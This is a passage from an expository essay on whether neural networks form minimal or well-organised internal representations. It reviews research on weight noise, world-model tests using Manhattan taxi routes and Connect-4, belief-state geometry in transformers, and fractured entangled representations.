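| Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | Two units that always agree |

For linear networks with two layers of weights, Braun and colleagues derived a formula that covers every set of weights with the lowest possible error on the training data. The hidden values are almost arbitrary. For a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights whose hidden values, plotted as points, formed an elephant. They also adjusted a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the labels it gave to the training images.

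One common method of comparing brains and networks measures how well one system's internal activity predicts the other's. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. This is a problem for anyone who relies on internal activity to make such comparisons.

### What noise rules out

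Real weights are rarely exact. Suppose a small random error, with variance σ², disturbs each weight in the two-weight network. For an input of 1, the average squared error of the output is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

If the noise affects the input instead, the average squared error is σ²(w₁w₂)², which is the same for every pair of weights with the same product. The table gives both errors for σ = 0.1.

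| w₂ | w₁ | Hidden value | Error from noisy weights | Error from noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | x | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 3x | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45x | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The last pair is the most robust to noisy weights, tied only with −2.45 and −2.45. Robustness to noisy weights therefore fixes the size of the hidden value but not its sign. Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. In the networks most robust to noisy weights, the training data determine how similar the hidden patterns for different inputs are, leaving only rotations and reflections of the whole set free. The hidden layers of these networks also carry no information from the training inputs that the task doesn't require. Many other networks with the same outputs carry this information in the hidden layer and cancel it with the next set of weights. Selecting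 for robustness to noisy inputs or for good performance on new data doesn't rule those networks out.

So noise can push a network to drop surplus distinctions even when its outputs don't require it. A spare unit with outgoing weights of 0 doesn't affect the output until noise moves those weights away from 0. In the majority-vote turnstile, noise had the opposite effect and made extra copies useful. Braun and colleagues saw both effects in ReLU networks, where spare units made the networks more fragile and duplicated units partly averaged out the noise.

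None of this shows that training finds the robust weights. *Learning the identity* (2026) addresses that question more directly by training small linear networks on noisy examples. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. Training quickly reaches weights with the right product, and it consistently tends towards some of these weights over others with the same expected error. The pattern of the noise partly determines which ones. The paper's formula predicts them well in most of the cases tested, but the paper doesn't prove that training always ends there.

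### The most visible feature may do little

Because units can be rescaled, it is also risky to judge a feature's importance by how strongly it shows up in recordings. Suppose a network's output is 6a + 6b, where a and b are inputs that vary equally. One hidden unit has the value 60a and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and another has the value 0.6b and an outgoing weight of 10. The first unit accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the hidden layer. A method that finds the main directions of variation would therefore detect a and probably miss b, even though the two inputs contribute equally to the output.

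A careless intervention can mislead in the other direction. Adding 1 to each unit changes the output by 0.1 in the first case and by 10 in the second, which makes b look a hundred times as important. A fair comparison changes each unit by an amount typical of its activity.

Some features that can be detected in a trained network play no part in its computation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that in a layer with many units, some weighted sum of the units' activations will often track a simple fact about the world, even if no later layer uses that sum.

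### Testing whether a model makes the right distinctions

Because internal activity is an uncertain guide, some researchers test behaviour instead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds that work like finite deterministic machines, such as board games and street maps. They ask whether a model trained to continue sequences treats histories as the real machine would. The usual test was whether the model's next move is legal, but a version of Connect-4 shows that passing this test can prove little.

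Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, 1,000⁷ of the 1,001⁷ possible boards have no full column, so every move is legal on 99.3% of boards. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, would therefore get a nearly perfect score for making legal moves.

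The test fails because two boards can allow the same next moves and differ only later. If column 3 has two free spaces on one board and three on the other, both boards accept two more discs there, but only the second accepts a third. Vafa and colleagues therefore use the Myhill–Nerode idea of comparing histories by their continuations. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each step a probability above a threshold, 1% in their main experiments.

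- *Compression*: after two histories that reach the same state, the model should allow the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: after two histories that reach different states, the model should allow different continuations, and the right ones. *Recall* is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model gets right. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are real.

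The random Connect-4 player scores perfectly on compression, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero.

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes (the shortest after random changes to the street lengths), and a third from random walks.

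| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Position decoded correctly | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of its journeys that stayed valid fell from 99% to about two-thirds. When they replaced 10%, the share fell below 10%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of journeys when half of its turns were replaced with random legal ones.

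The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. When they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just isolated errors.

A model fails the compression test when its outputs differ after two histories that should be equivalent, so its minimal equivalent makes distinctions that the real map doesn't. A low compression score is therefore not evidence of surplus states. The four-state turnstile has surplus states but would score perfectly, because they never affect the lamp.

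Some of those distinctions may be reasonable, though. On a noisy shortest route, the earlier turns carry information about which streets are currently slow, so the best way to continue could differ for two taxis at the same corner with the same destination. The test counts this as an error because it is based only on which turns are legal. This explanation applies much less to the random-walk model, which still failed to treat equivalent histories alike about half the time.

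Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. A model trained on championship games of Othello did badly on both measures, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. GPT-4 solved all their fully specified puzzles about seating three people, but its compression precision on partly specified ones was 21%. These results show that a model can perform well while making incoherent distinctions. They come from small models trained for the study and general language models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show that today's much stronger models have the same faults.

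In the later paper *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to track a system with 60 states, for example by adding numbers modulo 60. The turnstile, with two states, is the simplest system of this type. The model wrote down the current state after every step. They then applied compression and distinction to neurons instead of outputs. They compared which neurons in the late layers were active after different histories, and found nearly complete overlap when the histories led to the same state and almost none when they led to different states.

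The model worked out each new state mainly from the last state it had written and the next input, so the written text carried the memory from one step to the next. When the researchers put a false state in the last position, accuracy fell to 1.7%, although training on such errors raised it to about 90%. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, the model got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM, an older type of network that keeps its own running memory, got them all right. The transformer therefore matched the 60-state machine only over a limited range of inputs.

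### Distinctions that only later outputs need

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain why a model trained to predict one symbol at a time should also keep distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. One of their examples is a process that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then either symbol with equal probability. An ideal predictor starts reading at an unknown point in the pattern and updates the probability of each position as it reads. These probabilities make up its *belief state*.

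| Symbols so far | The 0 is due | The 1 is due | The random symbol is due | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. But suppose that symbol is a 0. After 1, 0, 0, the next one must be a 1, and after 0, 1, 0, it must be a 0. A predictor that merged the last two rows of the table would do just as well on the next symbol and worse on the one after.

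This is the reasoning behind causal states, and Shai and colleagues note that the belief states that keep recurring in the long run correspond to them. Training rewards these distinctions because it scores the model at every position, so a distinction that doesn't help at one position may reduce the error at a later one. A network that has only its running memory must keep all of these distinctions to predict optimally. This conclusion is less certain for a transformer, because it can look back at earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

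Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on several such processes. A transformer has a *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to. They looked for a linear map from these numbers to the belief states of an ideal predictor. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal emerged gradually in the network's activity during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map no longer produced the fractal.

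The more important test for minimality used a process with two random symbols followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal predictor passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the patterns recovered from the network closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed differences in the next prediction (R² = 0.31). A network that kept only what it needed for the next prediction should have merged the states that give the same one.

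The full set of distinctions was present only in all the layers together, not in any single layer. That makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next symbol. An investigator who examined that layer alone would have wrongly concluded that the network had discarded the distinctions.

These results show that the information is there in a simple format, but not that the network uses it in that format. Shai and colleagues say they did not test this directly. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same problem perfectly, in which the belief states are not arranged linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear format, though it may require the distinctions stored in it.

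Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied processes that no ordinary model with finitely many hidden states can generate. One of these processes can be described compactly with the mathematics of a single quantum bit. Networks trained on its output arranged their activity according to that description, even though they ran on ordinary computers. The process has infinitely many states, but the networks represent them in only a few dimensions. Whether the representation counts as small therefore depends on whether we count states or dimensions, and on which kinds of model we allow.

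In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with three hidden dimensions, into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about 11. As long as the processes are independent, both methods preserve the same distinctions, so a minimality test that counts states cannot distinguish them.

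The researchers then replaced some symbols at random, which made the smaller representation lose useful information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later, which improved prediction. When few symbols were random, the representations stayed small. This looks like the trade-off in the information bottleneck, with the networks at first using a smaller representation that predicted less accurately.

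All of these were small models trained on artificial data. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. For five of 13 candidate groups of features, the combined features predicted the model's next words better than the best single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and pushing the model's activity towards a particular corner of that structure also tended to change its writing accordingly. But the random groups also had sizeable effects of this kind, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

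### When does a network contain a world model?

Li and colleagues propose a definition that covers a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A lookup table for tic-tac-toe, like Block's conversation machine, would pass the behavioural tests, but the researchers think it is unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

Their definition starts with a world in some state w. An observation α(w), such as a camera image, goes into the network, whose first layers f₁ turn it into internal activity. A function φ gives a simplified picture of the world, for example a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network contains that picture if a simple readout g can recover it from the internal activity:

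g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Li and colleagues describe the picture as a kind of *homomorphic image* of the world, a simpler structure that merges many states of the world but preserves some of their organisation. Both φ and g have to be simple, or the definition would be trivial. Often g is a weighted sum, and φ is something a person can understand.

So far, this is little more than decodability. Li and colleagues add three conditions. We can apply them to the machine that reads a binary number and lights a lamp if the number is divisible by 3. The proposed world model is the remainder after division by 3.

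| Condition | What it excludes | The remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Anything an equally simple readout could recover from the input | Passes for long numbers, because no weighted sum of the digits gives it |
| Emergent | Anything a simple readout could recover from the output | Passes, because the lamp is dark for both 1 and 2 |
| Causal | Anything that doesn't help determine the output | Passes, because the lamp depends on it |

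The condition that the model be learned is hard to meet because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts about society and geography. If researchers can decode the locations of cities from a language model, the map may already have been in the data. They can check by trying the same readout on a random network. This check would also have revealed the problem with the translations of Sutter and colleagues that made untrained language models appear to follow an algorithm.

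The causal condition can hold for only part of the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the network's creators fixed this neuron at 1, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at 0, it wrote negative text. The neuron controlled the tone of the text but did not determine each character.

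These conditions go well beyond decodability, but they don't require minimality. Suppose the machine stores the remainder after division by 6. That remainder meets the definition because it is also learned and emergent, and it determines the lamp. But remainders 1 and 4 always lead to the same later outputs, and so do the other pairs that differ by 3. A minimality test would remove this surplus. The definition also doesn't cover whether the network can work out what will happen next, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave for later work. It is therefore a weaker notion of a model than the one Kennaway said thermostats lack.

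### Can the same outputs hide a worse representation?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in ways that matter. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the site altered those pictures' networks to produce variants. One lineage led to a picture of a skull.

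Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by stochastic gradient descent to produce the same skull. The two pictures look identical, and each shows its network's entire behaviour, since it includes the response to every coordinate. But the hidden units are very different. In the bred network, most of them respond almost identically to the left and right sides, and some correspond to features such as the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides remain separate until the output layer.

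Changing one weight in the bred network may open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They expect it to make further learning harder.

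Suppose one network uses a single weight to set the brightness of both eye sockets, and another uses a separate weight for each. All the weights are 6, so they produce the same picture. We then retrain both networks on a new picture in which only the left socket is visible and its brightness is 7. The first network changes both sockets to 7, while the second leaves the right one at 6. The first has learned more from the new picture if faces are symmetrical, but the second may do better if the new face is lit from one side.

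One objection is that the trained network may be well organised in a different set of coordinates, as the linear system is when written in p and q instead of x₁ and x₂. Kumar and colleagues looked at the activity along its main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. This is good evidence against the idea that a simple rotation would reveal the order, though it can't rule out every possible change of coordinates.

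The comparison may reflect the training conditions more than training in general. Breeding alters a network's weights in every generation, and people keep the variants whose pictures still look good, so it favours networks that tolerate changes to their weights, much as noisy weights do in the analysis by Braun and colleagues. The second network was trained to copy a single picture, with no other faces that would have made symmetry useful to learn. Kumar and colleagues stress that they are criticising the pursuit of one fixed objective, and don't claim that every use of gradient descent must have this result.

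Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is old. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. That suggests its method of addition depended on the objects being counted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but reply that their skull example shows how perfect outputs can hide a fractured organisation. The reply is logically sound, but it means that good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from interventions or further training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar point, saying that fractured representations match better ones on observed data but respond differently to interventions.

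The 2026 experiments by Shai and colleagues are more encouraging. Their transformers separated five independent processes, although nothing in the training was designed to make them do so, and Shai and colleagues take this as a reason to expect good representations from ordinary training. However, the data consisted of separate parts and the networks saw an enormous number of examples, so the result doesn't cover the sparse data where Kumar and colleagues expect the most trouble.

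Two of Kumar's co-authors have since found a way to encourage more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its hidden activity easy to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, this produced nearly the same output as ordinary training, but the hidden patterns followed the butterfly's shape more closely.

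They also tested transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. Adding the method to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, cut the number of training steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12 compared with weight decay alone. This supports the view that compact, regular activity helps learning. It doesn't directly test Kumar's claim, which would require comparing how two networks with the same outputs learn something new.

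For a network whose weights will never change, the difference between the two skulls is an implementation detail, because no input can reveal it. If the chosen behaviour includes responses to further training, the difference becomes functional, but so do many others. In the two-weight network, a small training step changes the product w₁w₂ by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂². The network with weights 6 and 1 therefore starts learning a new product about 2.8 times (37/13) as fast as the one with weights 2 and 3, but few people would say that it represents the task differently for that reason. Anyone who includes learning in the test has to decide whether to count how fast a network learns or only how it then responds to inputs that the new training didn't cover.
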